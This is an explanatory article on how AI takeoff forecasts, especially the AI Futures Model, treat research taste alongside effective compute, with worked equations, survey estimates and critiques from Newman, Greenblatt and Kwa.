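# Research taste as a separate variable in models of AI takeoff

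## What are effective compute and research taste?

AI companies already use their AI systems to help build the next ones. AI takeoff is the period in which those systems go from automating parts of AI research to far exceeding humans, and the term also covers how fast that happens. Estimates of its length vary widely. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates the time from an AI that can do any coding task a top company's best engineer does, but faster and more cheaply, to an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Its median estimate was about one year, with an 80% interval from three months to more than seventy years.

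Forecasters study takeoff with mathematical models, in which a few equations link the resources put into AI research to the resulting capability. Most of these models summarise AI progress in a single number, effective compute. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, published a newer model called the AI Futures Model. It includes a second quantity, research taste, which is roughly the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

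### Effective compute

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train an AI system, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs. More training compute generally produces a more capable system. Researchers also keep improving algorithms and data, so reaching a given level of capability takes less compute each year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than the much older GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although both systems took the same amount of training compute.

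Software efficiency (S) measures this kind of improvement as the capability developers get from each unit of training compute, relative to a base year. If the base year's methods needed three units of compute to reach a capability that this year's methods reach with one, S is 3. "Software" here includes training data as well as algorithms, and Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of the gain.

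Effective compute (E) is the product of the two:

E = training compute × S

Suppose a company trains its next system on 4 times the hardware for the same length of time, and its researchers have made training 3 times as efficient. Effective compute has grown by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12. With its old methods, the company would have needed 12 times its old training compute to get a system this good. A rival with 12 times the old hardware and no new ideas would reach the same value of E, as would a rival with the old hardware and methods 12 times as efficient. The measure appeals to forecasters because it puts hardware and ideas on one scale.

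Researchers can't measure S directly, though. They infer it from how much compute past systems took to reach a given score, and developers often keep those figures private. The Epoch AI essay estimates that software progress is around a factor of 10 per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. For pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, the error bars of the published estimates together range from a factor of about 1.1 to 300 per year.

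Writing E as a simple product also assumes that a better method saves the same factor of compute at every scale, which is not always true. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Some of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ideas that save more compute at larger scales. Existing analyses of software-driven takeoff mostly treat S as one number that does not vary with scale.

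Effective compute came into AI forecasting through Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which used the human brain as a yardstick to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. It then assumed that better algorithms would lower that requirement at a steady rate. Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023, which Epoch AI coded and presented in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, replaced the steady rate with research that AI itself speeds up. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a later comparison, which found that both Cotra and Davidson had set the yearly growth of effective compute too low.

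### The feedback loop and diminishing returns

Davidson's change matters because it completes a feedback loop. AI systems help with research that raises software efficiency, which makes AI more capable on the same hardware and therefore more helpful with research. Lifland described this loop on episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, an AI safety podcast: "they get more capable, which makes them faster at doing research". AI could also help design better chips, but Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that this route is slower because improved hardware takes a long time to produce at scale, while a company can apply an improved algorithm almost immediately.

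Part of this loop is already running. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labor in the company's research organisation. Researchers were writing more code and running more experiments. People still set the research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI does not expect overall progress to speed up as much as these activity figures, because research has other bottlenecks.

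Something also pushes against the loop, which is that researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Takeoff models commonly express this with a law adapted from the economist Charles Jones's work on growth:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

The left side is how fast software efficiency is rising at a given moment. Research effort is the total useful research being done at that moment. The exponent β (beta) sets how much harder further progress becomes as software improves. The AI Futures Model relies on this law, and so does *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

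β is easier to interpret after dividing both sides by S, which makes the percentage growth rate of software efficiency equal to research effort divided by S^β. If β were 0, the divisor would be 1, and constant research effort would produce constant percentage growth. If β is 1, research effort has to double every time software efficiency doubles to keep the growth rate constant. For values in between, each doubling of S multiplies the required effort by 2^β.

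With constant effort, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^β times as long as the one before. If β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes one year, the second takes about 1.4 years and the third takes 2. METR uses β values from 0.3 to 1, so each doubling would take between 1.2 and 2 times as long as the one before. Kwa calls his parameter values "basically educated guesses", and β is one of the two that shift his forecast the most.

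Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives two reasons for diminishing returns to software research: the easiest improvements are found first, and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. In METR's equations, β covers only the first effect, and a separate exponent on labor accounts for crowding.

Research effort need not stay constant. If better AI makes it grow faster than S^β, growth speeds up. Otherwise, growth slows down even while the AI keeps improving. The outcome therefore depends on what research effort consists of.

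### Experiment compute

Some of it is experiment compute, the computing power a company spends on research trials rather than on training its main models or serving its users. This is different from the computing power in the definition of E. AI research proceeds largely by trial. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes an experiment as training a new model from scratch and checking whether a tweak to the training process made it better. Every experiment uses chips, and researchers constantly hit limits on how many they can run.

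Spending data suggest that experiments are more than a small addition to the main training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated what share of three companies' research and development compute went to the final runs that produced released models. The share was 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion, and 22.6% and 12.3% for the smaller Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. By contrast, Kokotajlo and Lifland sketched a typical month in which most of the compute goes to one big training run and teams share the rest, each doing one small run a week and testing its code on even smaller ones.

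The rest paid for experiments, but also for generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released. These figures measure spending, so they probably overstate how much computation the experiments did, because chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during a final training run. Even so, a forecaster who knows only the size of a company's largest training run knows little about how much the company can experiment.

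In a takeoff model, the two kinds of compute affect E differently. Doubling the compute in a company's main training run doubles E for that run without any new ideas, but doubling its experiment compute does not change E until researchers discover something that raises S.

### Research taste

How much researchers discover depends on which experiments they run. Imagine two researchers trying to improve the training text for a small language model. Each has 40 hours on one H100, a data-center chip made by NVIDIA, and the same coding agent, which builds and runs whatever experiment the researcher describes. The first researcher tries one setting after another for filtering the text and keeps whichever gives the model the highest score. The second starts by repeating the same training run a few times to learn how much the score varies by chance, then picks experiments that would distinguish between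 two explanations for the model's poor performance. The second researcher needs 20 hours to reach the score that the first reaches after 40.

Both researchers had the same hardware and the same coder. They differed in research taste, which is how well they chose experiments and drew conclusions from them. On *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark with a similar setup, the second researcher would have twice the taste of the first, because the second reached the same score with half the compute. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts also checked whether their results were due to chance. They measured the spread between repeated runs in their first experiment and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that spread.

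Jaffe and Sherburn divide research taste into three abilities:

- Choosing problems: deciding that the training data, say, deserves the next month's work and the optimizer does not.
- Designing experiments: deciding what to vary, what to hold fixed, how large a run to pay for and when to stop it.
- Interpreting results: deciding whether a difference is real, what caused it and what to try next.

Experimental taste consists of designing experiments and interpreting their results once somebody has set the problem, and it is the only part of research taste that *TasteVal* covers. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt at a benchmark, makes a similar distinction, comparing strategic taste to picking which mountain to climb and tactical taste to choosing how to climb it. The choice of problem can matter more than anything that follows, because even a researcher with excellent experimental taste can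 spend a year on a question whose answer nobody needs. In presenting a test of judgment about AI safety proposals, Anthropic researchers similarly note that some proposals are far more important or tractable than others and that a poor initial direction can waste substantial time or resources.

Implementation is the rest of the work, which is writing the code, debugging it and running the experiments. OpenAI's report on its own research uses a scheme from Epoch AI to sort agents' work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Taste is used mainly in deciding, designing and analyzing, while implementation consists mainly of building and running. The fit is loose because the design phase includes engineering specifications as well as research ideas.

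In practice, the boundary between research taste and engineering is blurry. Someone debugging a training run also forms guesses, chooses what to check and interprets the result, all within minutes. Kwa regards early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding already involves, and his model has no separate variable for it. The distinction is clearest when one party decides what to build and another builds it, as in the example of the two researchers, or in a laboratory where senior scientists direct many engineers or AI agents.

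The AI Futures Model represents research taste (T) as a multiplier on experiment throughput (X), the quantity of experiments a project completes with its coding labor and experiment compute. The product of T and X is the research effort in the law of diminishing returns. A project with T = 2 learns as much from 100 experiments as a project with T = 1 learns from 200 of the same size. Jaffe and Sherburn instead apply the taste multiplier to experiment compute. The two scales can differ because doubling a project's compute less than doubles the experiments it completes if coding labor is also scarce.

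Effective compute describes an AI system and how its developers trained it, while research taste describes whoever directs the research, whether a person, an AI or a mixed team. If a company's best scientist resigns, the company loses some taste, but the effective compute of the model it trained last month does not change. S then rises more slowly, and so does the effective compute of later systems.

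## Why did modelers add research taste?

The AI Futures Project's case for a fast takeoff relied on research taste before the project made it a variable in the AI Futures Model. In April 2025 the project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland set out the estimates behind that pace in *Takeoff Forecast*. They argued that a shortage of hardware would soon limit the gains from faster coding, and that a fast takeoff would then depend on AI systems choosing better experiments than people do.

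### Selecting experiments and implementing them

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the work of improving AI software into experiment selection, which they also call research taste, and experiment implementation. They expected AI to take over implementation first because coding is easier to teach. Developers have plenty of human-written code to train AI on, and they can generate more practice material because a computer can check whether a program passes its tests. It is much harder to check whether a piece of research contributes substantially to its field. The AI systems of 2025 fitted this pattern, helping more with coding than with experiment selection.

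The forecast therefore has separate milestones for coding and for research as a whole. A superhuman coder matches a company's best coder, works 30 times as fast, and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard in every part of AI research. Between the two milestones, the company's best scientists decide what to try and large teams of AI agents carry it out.

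The forecasters were very uncertain about how long that intermediate period would last. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. Otherwise, they guessed that people working without AI help or extra compute would need about 4 years to close the gap, with an 80% interval from 1.5 to 10 years. They gave a 30% chance that closing it would take new science, perhaps because a researcher has to learn from far less data than a coder does. With AI speeding up the work, their simulation gave a median of under 4 months.

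### Why faster coding is not enough

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder's higher speed, extra copies and top-level skill would make coding about 100 times as fast. Research as a whole would speed up far less, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to discuss the results and agree on what to try next.

Suppose a team spends five days coding an experiment and another five running it and studying the results. If coding becomes 100 times as fast, the cycle shrinks from 10 days to 5.05. That nearly doubles the pace of research, and even instant coding would only double it.

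The forecasters expected more than a doubling because cheap coding would also change how a company uses its hardware. They estimated that a team given all of a company's chips, instead of a fifth of them, would ordinarily go only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would have little useful to do while the team wrote code. With a superhuman coder, each experiment could start soon after the last one finished, and the team might go about 5 times as fast. They multiplied together several effects of this kind:

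| Effect of a superhuman coder | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| The company can give all its hardware to the most important project for a while | 1.5 to 3 |
| Teams run smaller experiments where these are good enough | 1.2 to 2 |
| Teams waste less compute on bugs and on runs they should have stopped | 1.2 to 2 |
| Each experiment tests more things at once | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| The coders are copies of each other and share blind spots | 0.8 to 1 |

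The product was 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10, and the modelers settled on 5, which they called just a guess. Some of these gains already involve taste, for example in deciding how small an experiment can be and when to stop it, so the factor of 5 probably includes some better judgment as well as faster coding.

In 2026, Lifland still expected a ceiling of this kind. He told AXRP that in the newer model, unlimited coding labor would make research perhaps 15 times faster if taste and experiment compute stayed as they are.

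Adding more and faster researchers runs into the same shortage of compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined speeding up everyone at a company 30-fold on the same hardware, which would leave each person with a thirtieth of the compute per hour of their own working time. From informal polls, they guessed that researchers with a tenth of their usual compute would work at 40% of their usual pace, and they extrapolated that the sped-up company would progress about 7 times as fast. Having 30 times as many of these researchers would add a factor of only 3, so 900 times as much labor would produce about 21 times as much progress.

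They then added a factor of 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best researcher and subtracted something for the lost diversity. This gave about 25 for a superhuman AI researcher. A more direct breakdown, like the one for the superhuman coder, had given 417, which they rejected because it felt too high.

Above that level, the forecast's speedups come from taste. The next milestone is a superintelligent AI researcher, which exceeds the best human by twice the gap between a company's median and best researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that one such gap in taste multiplies the speedup by 3.25. Two gaps would multiply it by 3.25², or about 10, raising it from 25 to 250.

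### How much do researchers differ in taste?

The 3.25 came from a small survey that Kokotajlo and Lifland ran between November 2024 and March 2025. They asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary versions of their company, one where everyone was as good as its best researcher and one where everyone was as good as its median researcher. The median of eight answers was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first version. For research taste alone, leaving out engineering, the median was 3.25. The AI Futures Model later used a similar ratio, 3.70.

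Eight of the forecasters' friends are a poor sample of the industry, and the two companies they were asked about were hypothetical. Their answers are a useful record of what insiders believe, but nobody checked them against what researchers had discovered. Any error in the ratio also compounds, because the forecast applies it more than once. If the true ratio were 2, two gaps would multiply the speedup by 4, raising it from 25 to 100 instead of 250.

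The forecast also needed an assumption about how far taste can improve beyond the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed it could reach at least 1,000 times the best human's level from experiment selection alone, which is equivalent to multiplying by the 3.25 gap about six times. They saw no sharp diminishing returns among the best researchers and no reason to think that people are near the limits of intelligence. They also used a version of Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a while will probably last about as long again. By analogy, they guessed that the best researcher on a thousand or a million Earths would have about 10 times the taste of today's best. AI developers could go further, because they can try designs unlike any human brain.

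They called this reasoning "highly speculative", and the evidence for it is thin. The survey's eight answers span a factor of about 3, and the forecast extends that range by a factor of 1,000. A ceiling at 10 times the best human's taste would fit the answers just as well.

The modelers also used pay as evidence. AI companies pay their top researchers far more than their typical ones, which would make sense if the top researchers were far better. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that superstars at the leading companies earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, but argues that this could happen even if they were only slightly better.

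The argument uses economist Sherwin Rosen's superstar effect, in which small differences in ability become large differences in pay when one person's work reaches a huge market and several weaker people cannot replace one stronger person. An Olympic sprinter who wins by a tenth of a second, for example, gets most of the rewards. AI research meets both conditions, because close to a billion people use the same few ChatGPT models and companies can run only a limited number of experiments. Competition between companies raises pay further, and some of the pay is for trade secrets or management.

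Epoch AI illustrates this with a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of them and a very good researcher from two, so the superstar is only 1.5 times as productive. But the company can't make up the difference by hiring a second very good researcher, who would tend to find the same two insights. If the labor market works roughly this way, high salaries are weak evidence for a ratio of 3.25 and weaker evidence for a headroom of 1,000. The example does support treating taste separately from the number of researchers, because extra people don't replace better judgment when compute is scarce.

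### Taste as the best of several draws

Lifland had earlier tried to model the choice of experiments directly, by coding a simulation of the research process in early 2024, according to the appendix of Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast. The program's outline, *Pseudocode for the model*, starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each would raise algorithmic efficiency by some factor and take a certain time to design, program, run and analyze. The program draws these factors and times from lognormal distributions, in which most values are modest and a few are very large.

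Ten research teams work through the pool, each with up to three experiments under way. When a team with taste T is ready to start another, it draws T experiments at random and picks the one with the highest value per week of the team's own working time. Once the team has analyzed the result, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute go up. Better AI then speeds up every stage of later experiments except the run itself, although closer monitoring can shorten that too. As the other stages get shorter, a team spends more of its time waiting for hardware.

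A simplified example shows how much choosing helps. Suppose all experiments take equally long, and the logarithm of their value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation (σ) of 1. Let the median experiment be worth 1, and let F(x) be the probability that a random experiment is worth less than x. The best of T draws is worth less than x only if all T draws are, which has probability F(x)^T. The median value of the best pick is therefore the x that solves

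F(x)^T = 1/2

For T = 10, F(x) must be 0.933. That point lies 1.5 standard deviations above the mean of the logarithm, so x = e^1.5, or about 4.5. The same calculation gives about 12 for T = 100 and about 24 for T = 1,000. Each time a team considers ten times as many experiments, it does better, but by a smaller factor.

In the simulation, T is the number of candidates a team considers, and T = 10 typically brings a gain of 4.5. The later AI Futures Model instead uses T for the gain itself.

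The example also suggests a limit on the gains from better taste. With σ = 1, the best experiment in a pool of 10,000 is typically worth about 45 times the median one, so even a perfect chooser could gain no more than that from a single pick. With σ = 2, it is worth about 2,000 times the median. Whether a 1,000-fold gain is possible depends on how unequal experiments are and on whether a better researcher can also think of experiments that were never in the pool. A survey about the gap between colleagues provides little evidence about either of these factors.

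The simulation remained a sketch. Its outline lists giving the teams different levels of taste as future work, and Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote in 2025 that they had not found time to explore the approach in detail.

### Why taste instead of more workers?

The April 2025 forecast had no variable for taste. The forecasters assigned a speedup to each milestone, such as 25x for a superhuman AI researcher, and their beliefs about taste influenced those numbers. They also had to guess how many years people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help. Lifland told AXRP that the method's biggest weakness was that nobody really knows how to estimate those years. The forecast also assumed that the company's supply of compute would stay fixed.

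The AI Futures Project wanted its December 2025 model to include growing compute and calculate the speedup at every moment, so it had to decide what better AI adds to research. Davidson and Houlden's earlier analysis of a software-driven takeoff converts all gains into more parallel workers. The AI Futures Project's modelers considered the number of workers a much less natural unit than the quality of research taste.

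The bottleneck argument explains part of this preference. Lifland said on AXRP that a project with unlimited coders and fixed taste can code anything instantly but gets no better at choosing which experiments to run. Better taste multiplies what the project gets from the same chips. He therefore expects any very fast intelligence explosion to come mostly from taste.

Better judgment is hard to represent as a larger number of workers. If the first 900-fold increase in labor brings a 21-fold gain, as in the 2025 forecast, and later increases bring less, then matching an AI with slightly better judgment may take an enormous number of extra workers, or may be impossible with any number. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also treats improving each AI's taste and running more "simulated researchers" as separate ways to speed up research.

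Modelers also had a practical reason to treat taste separately. Lifland said on AXRP that people at AI companies have at least some intuition about the gap in taste between their median and best colleagues. A modeler can ask them about that gap, then separately estimate how quickly AI moves through the human range from skills where it has already done so. Lifland hopes that experiments will eventually replace the survey answers, and said that almost nobody had publicly studied how quickly AI improves at taste.

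Modeling taste separately makes a model more complex. METR counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model, about six of which exist only to describe taste. Kwa's simpler model has 8 in total, and he warns that complex models can be more sensitive to their assumptions. Because his model leaves taste out, he uses it to forecast when AI will automate AI research, but not to forecast takeoff. He says that takeoff could go faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient.

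### The objection from Amdahl's law

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, questioned the large speedups in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that stay slow limit how fast the whole can go. In the ten-day research cycle above, for example, speeding up half of the work could at most double the pace. Newman pointed out that besides experiments, AI research includes collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety. The speedup of 2,000 times that the forecast assigned to superintelligence would be possible only if almost nothing stayed slow.

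Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection and used research taste to answer it. They imagined an AI that is far better than people at selecting experiments but worse at implementing them. If implementation takes half of all research time and never gets faster, Amdahl's law means a company can at most double the number of experiments it finishes in a month. Even then, the AI can more than double the pace of progress by picking experiments that teach the company more.

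This answer works for any task that grows with the number of experiments. A company that needs a tenth as many experiments also needs a tenth of the coding and waiting. The answer works less well for tasks that every improved model requires, no matter how researchers found the improvement, such as gathering data from medical specialists or running safety tests. In an example from the comments under Newman's post, AI is little better than people at ten activities that together make up 1% of the work, so progress could speed up at most 100 times. Better taste would raise that limit only if it reduced the need for those ten activities.

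Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the milestones' definitions already rule this case out. An AI counts as a superhuman AI researcher only if it beats the best people at whatever would otherwise hold research up. It also works 30 times as fast, so even tasks it does only as well as a person would speed up 30-fold. Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* and withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, but he added that such broad milestones might take longer to reach.

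Greenblatt thought the more important question was how far better researchers can make up for scarce compute. He guessed that a company's median employee is 10 times worse at using compute than its best, so an AI two such gaps above the best employee would be 100 times better than that employee. Squaring the survey's ratios gives about 39 for all research skills together and about 11 for taste alone. These guesses differ by almost a factor of ten, even before extrapolating further beyond the human range. One question Newman wanted someone to investigate was how much more an AI with superhuman taste could get out of each experiment.

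Newman and Lifland also disagreed about when AI would acquire taste. Newman expected AI to learn to choose better experiments well after it learned to implement them. Lifland replied that the delay might be short. A coding project that takes a person months also involves vague goals and intermediate steps that are hard to check, so an AI that has learned to handle it may have learned much of what research judgment requires. He added that taste does not seem to consist of many separate skills that AI would have to master one by one, and he asked Newman for counterexamples.

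Another commenter under Newman's post listed three ways an AI could become better at choosing experiments. It could observe many more experiments, learn more than people do from each one, or make up for weak taste by reasoning at length. The commenter expected the returns to extra reasoning to diminish quickly. Existing research logs and interviews with researchers might give the AI a head start, but people at the company would still have more total experience, much of it unwritten.

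*You Can't Skip Exploration* argues that even the fastest and best-informed reasoner would have to run experiments to discover anything new. Reasoning can improve the choice of experiments, alongside taste for the particular field. If taste comes largely from experience with experiments, a company short of experiment compute would also be slower to develop the taste that could make up for the shortage.

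## How does research taste enter the AI Futures Model's equations?

The AI Futures Model uses equations to describe the feedback loop between AI and AI research. Effective compute determines how much of the coding AI can do and how good its research taste is. Both of these raise research effort, which in turn raises effective compute. The modelers simulate this loop from the present day onward many times, using different values for the uncertain inputs. *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project post that introduced the model, divides the future into three stages, which all use the same formulas. AI first automates coding, then research taste, and then improves itself without human researchers.

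### From coders and chips to experiments

The company in the model divides its computing power in fixed proportions among training its main AI, running experiments and running AI coders. Its coding work consists of many tasks, some much harder than others. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of these tasks and becomes more efficient at the ones it can already do. The company allocates its human and AI coders across the tasks to get the most done.

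The tasks that AI can't do limit total coding labor (L). Suppose AI does 100 times as much work as people used to on half of the tasks, and all the people move to the other half, doubling the labor there. With the model's default setting, L rises by a factor of only 2.8.

Coders working in parallel also get in each other's way, so the model uses roughly the square root of coding labor, L^0.5. Multiplying the number of coders by 100 helps about as much as making the same coders work 10 times as fast. Experiment compute (C) has diminishing returns too, with an exponent of 0.65, so 10 times the chips count as about 4.5 times as many.

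Experiment throughput combines the two:

X = [α × (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α) × (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. The weight α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how much experiments depend on compute. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily coding labor can make up for missing compute. If ρ were 1, the company could swap one for the other at a fixed rate. The more negative ρ is, the more the scarcer input limits X. The median estimate is only slightly negative, at −0.155, but any negative value caps X for a given amount of compute, however much coding labor is added.

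If C and L are measured relative to today, so that X starts at 1, and α is 0.66, unlimited coding labor would raise X to about 15, the ceiling Lifland gave on the AXRP podcast. Ten times the experiment compute would raise X to 2.6. A tenth of the compute would lower it to 0.36, close to the 40% that Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed from their informal polls in 2025.

The modelers chose the settings for this formula by estimating how research would go in hypothetical cases, such as people getting 10 times the compute or unlimited coding labor. They are very unsure about the ceiling, with a 90% interval of 2 to 201.

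### From experiments to effective compute

Research taste comes in at the next step:

research effort = T × X

T multiplies all of X, so a shortage of chips does not reduce the percentage gain from better taste. Coding labor sits inside the brackets of the previous formula, where the shortage does limit it. Continuing the example, here is what a company would need for a given gain in research effort if it improved only its taste or only its coding labor:

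| Gain in research effort | Taste needed | Coding labor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 times | about 100 times |
| 4 times | 4 times | about 50,000 times |
| 8 times | 8 times | about 2 billion times |
| 16 times | 16 times | no amount is enough |

The last column depends heavily on the ceiling. If unlimited coding labor could speed up research 201-fold instead of 15-fold, an 8-fold gain would take about 6,000 times the coding labor instead of 2 billion times.

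Research effort then raises software efficiency, S, with diminishing returns, according to dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort. Multiplying S by training compute gives the new effective compute, which completes the loop.

### The taste of people and of AI

The modelers give the median researcher at an AI company a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.70. They assume a lognormal distribution in between, meaning the logarithm of taste follows a bell curve, so each standard deviation above the median multiplies taste by the same factor.

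The 99.9th percentile lies about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. A factor of 3.70 is 1.89 doublings, so each standard deviation is worth 1.89 / 3.09 = 0.61 doublings. If z is the number of standard deviations above the median, then

T = 2^(0.61 × z)

A researcher one standard deviation above the median has a taste of about 1.5, and one standard deviation below it about 0.65.

The model places AI on the same scale. Its position rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute:

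z = z₀ + k × log₂(E / E₀)

Here E₀ is the effective compute at which AI becomes an Automated Coder, z₀ is the AI's position at that moment, and the slope k is the number of standard deviations the AI gains each time effective compute doubles. Substituting z into the formula for T makes T a power law in effective compute. In the AI Futures Project's median case, AI taste doubles 0.248 times for each doubling of effective compute, so k is 0.248 / 0.61, or about 0.41.

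With these values, multiplying effective compute by 10 multiplies an AI's taste by about 1.8. The AI needs about 200 times the effective compute to get from the level of the median researcher to the 99.9th percentile.

### How the model combines people and AI

A company partway through automating research has both human and AI researchers, but the equation for research effort takes a single value of T. In the model, AI replaces every person whose taste is worse than its own. The project's taste is then the average over the remaining people and the AI, with the AI counted once for each person it replaced.

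Take a small lab with five researchers whose tastes are 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.5 and 3.7. Their average is 1.5. The table shows what happens as the AI's taste doubles repeatedly:

| AI's taste | Tastes in the lab | Project's taste (T) | Increase in T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.5, 3.7 | 1.5 | |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1.5, 3.7 | 1.64 | 9% |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3.7 | 2.34 | 43% |
| 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 71% |
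| 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 100% |

The AI improves by the same factor in every row, but the lab benefits little at first because the AI replaces only the lab's weakest researchers. Once the AI is better than all the lab's researchers, the lab gets the full benefit of each improvement.

The same is true of a large company. With the model's default distribution, the average taste of an all-human staff is 1.09, slightly above the median because a few people are much better than the rest. An AI as good as the median researcher replaces half the staff but raises the average to only 1.23, a gain of 12%. A forecaster using this rule would therefore expect AI taste to speed up research only slightly until AI was better than most of the company's researchers.

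### Where the numbers come from

The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's inputs are grounded in data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The taste equations need three inputs: how much people differ in research taste, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how good AI's taste is when it first automates coding.

The figure of 3.70 for human differences, like the ratio of 3.25 in the 2025 forecast, is based on the opinions of people with inside knowledge of AI companies.

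The modelers estimated the slope from historical data on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on a variety of metrics, and assumed that taste would follow a similar course. For example, if AI went from the level of a median player of some game to that of the best player in a thousand while effective compute grew 200-fold (7.6 doublings), it would have climbed 3.09 standard deviations, or about 0.4 per doubling. That is almost exactly the model's median slope.

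This is better evidence than a guess, but it comes from skills that people have been able to score, and good research is harder to check. AI could therefore take longer to cross the human range in taste than it did in games or exams. The modelers' simulations cover a wide range of slopes and assume that runs with fast progress in coding tend to have fast progress in taste too.

The starting level is a judgment, because nobody has yet observed the taste of an AI that can replace a whole coding staff. Kokotajlo checked his own settings at the point when AI makes coding about 10 times as fast. In his December 2025 simulation this happened in May 2030, and the AI then had the taste of a median researcher at an AI company. "Sounds about right to me," he wrote. He also thought a 10-fold coding speedup was a better guide to an AI's taste than the length of the coding tasks it could complete, which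 was the measure the model used at the time.

Since the model specifies how much taste the AI has when it automates coding, the forecast for coding also affects the forecast for taste. If a modeler lowers the effective compute required to automate coding, AI in the model also reaches every level of taste with less effective compute, even without new evidence about taste.

The slope influences takeoff more than the other two inputs. In the modelers' sensitivity analysis, the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence depended strongly on it. The AI Futures Project also says the slope accounts for most of the difference in self-improvement between this model and its faster AI 2027 predecessor. The earlier forecast used a similar gap between median and top researchers, but its milestones implied that AI would improve at taste more quickly.

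### Milestones on the taste scale

An Automated Coder does not need any particular level of research taste. An AI qualifies if it could replace all of today's human coders, using 5% of the company's compute, without coding more slowly than they would without AI. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the same milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

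A Superhuman AI Researcher has the taste of the top human researcher, so T is 3.70. If a company used it today in place of its researchers, the AI would choose experiments as well as they would if all of them were as skilled as the best one. The AI may use 1% of the company's compute for this, and it must also qualify as an Automated Coder. The compute budget for coding is larger because companies currently spend more human labor on coding than on choosing experiments. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is easier to reach here than in Kokotajlo and Lifland's 2025 forecast, which also required higher speed and many copies.

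A superintelligent AI researcher is two median-to-best gaps above the best human, as in the 2025 forecast. In standard deviations,

z = 3.09 + 2 × 3.09 = 9.27

Each gap multiplies taste by 3.70, so three gaps multiply it by 3.70³, or about 51. The definition involves drawing researchers from an imaginary, unlimited supply of parallel Earths. On a bell curve, only about one person in 10^20 would be this far above the median. With the median slope, AI would need about 40,000 times more effective compute to reach this level from the Superhuman AI Researcher.

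The model also estimates when AI will match or exceed people at nearly all cognitive work. For this estimate, the modelers guess how much more AI must improve after it has automated research, measured in multiples of the gap between the median and top human. They call this translation from research ability to general ability very rough.

### Do top researchers count for more than their share?

Thomas Kwa, who later built METR's simpler model, questioned parts of the taste equations after discussing them with the modelers. One of his concerns was how the model averages taste across researchers. He thought the best 0.3% of researchers probably contribute more than their number and their taste of 3.70 would suggest, because they set directions for other people. In the model, they account for 0.003 × 3.70 = 0.011 of the average taste of 1.09, or about 1%.

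If the best researcher in the five-person lab chose everyone's experiments, the lab would already work with a taste of 3.7. Replacing the other four with better AI would not improve the choice of experiments until the AI was better than the best researcher. But under the averaging rule, T rises from 1.5 to 3.7 over the same period, which more than doubles research effort.

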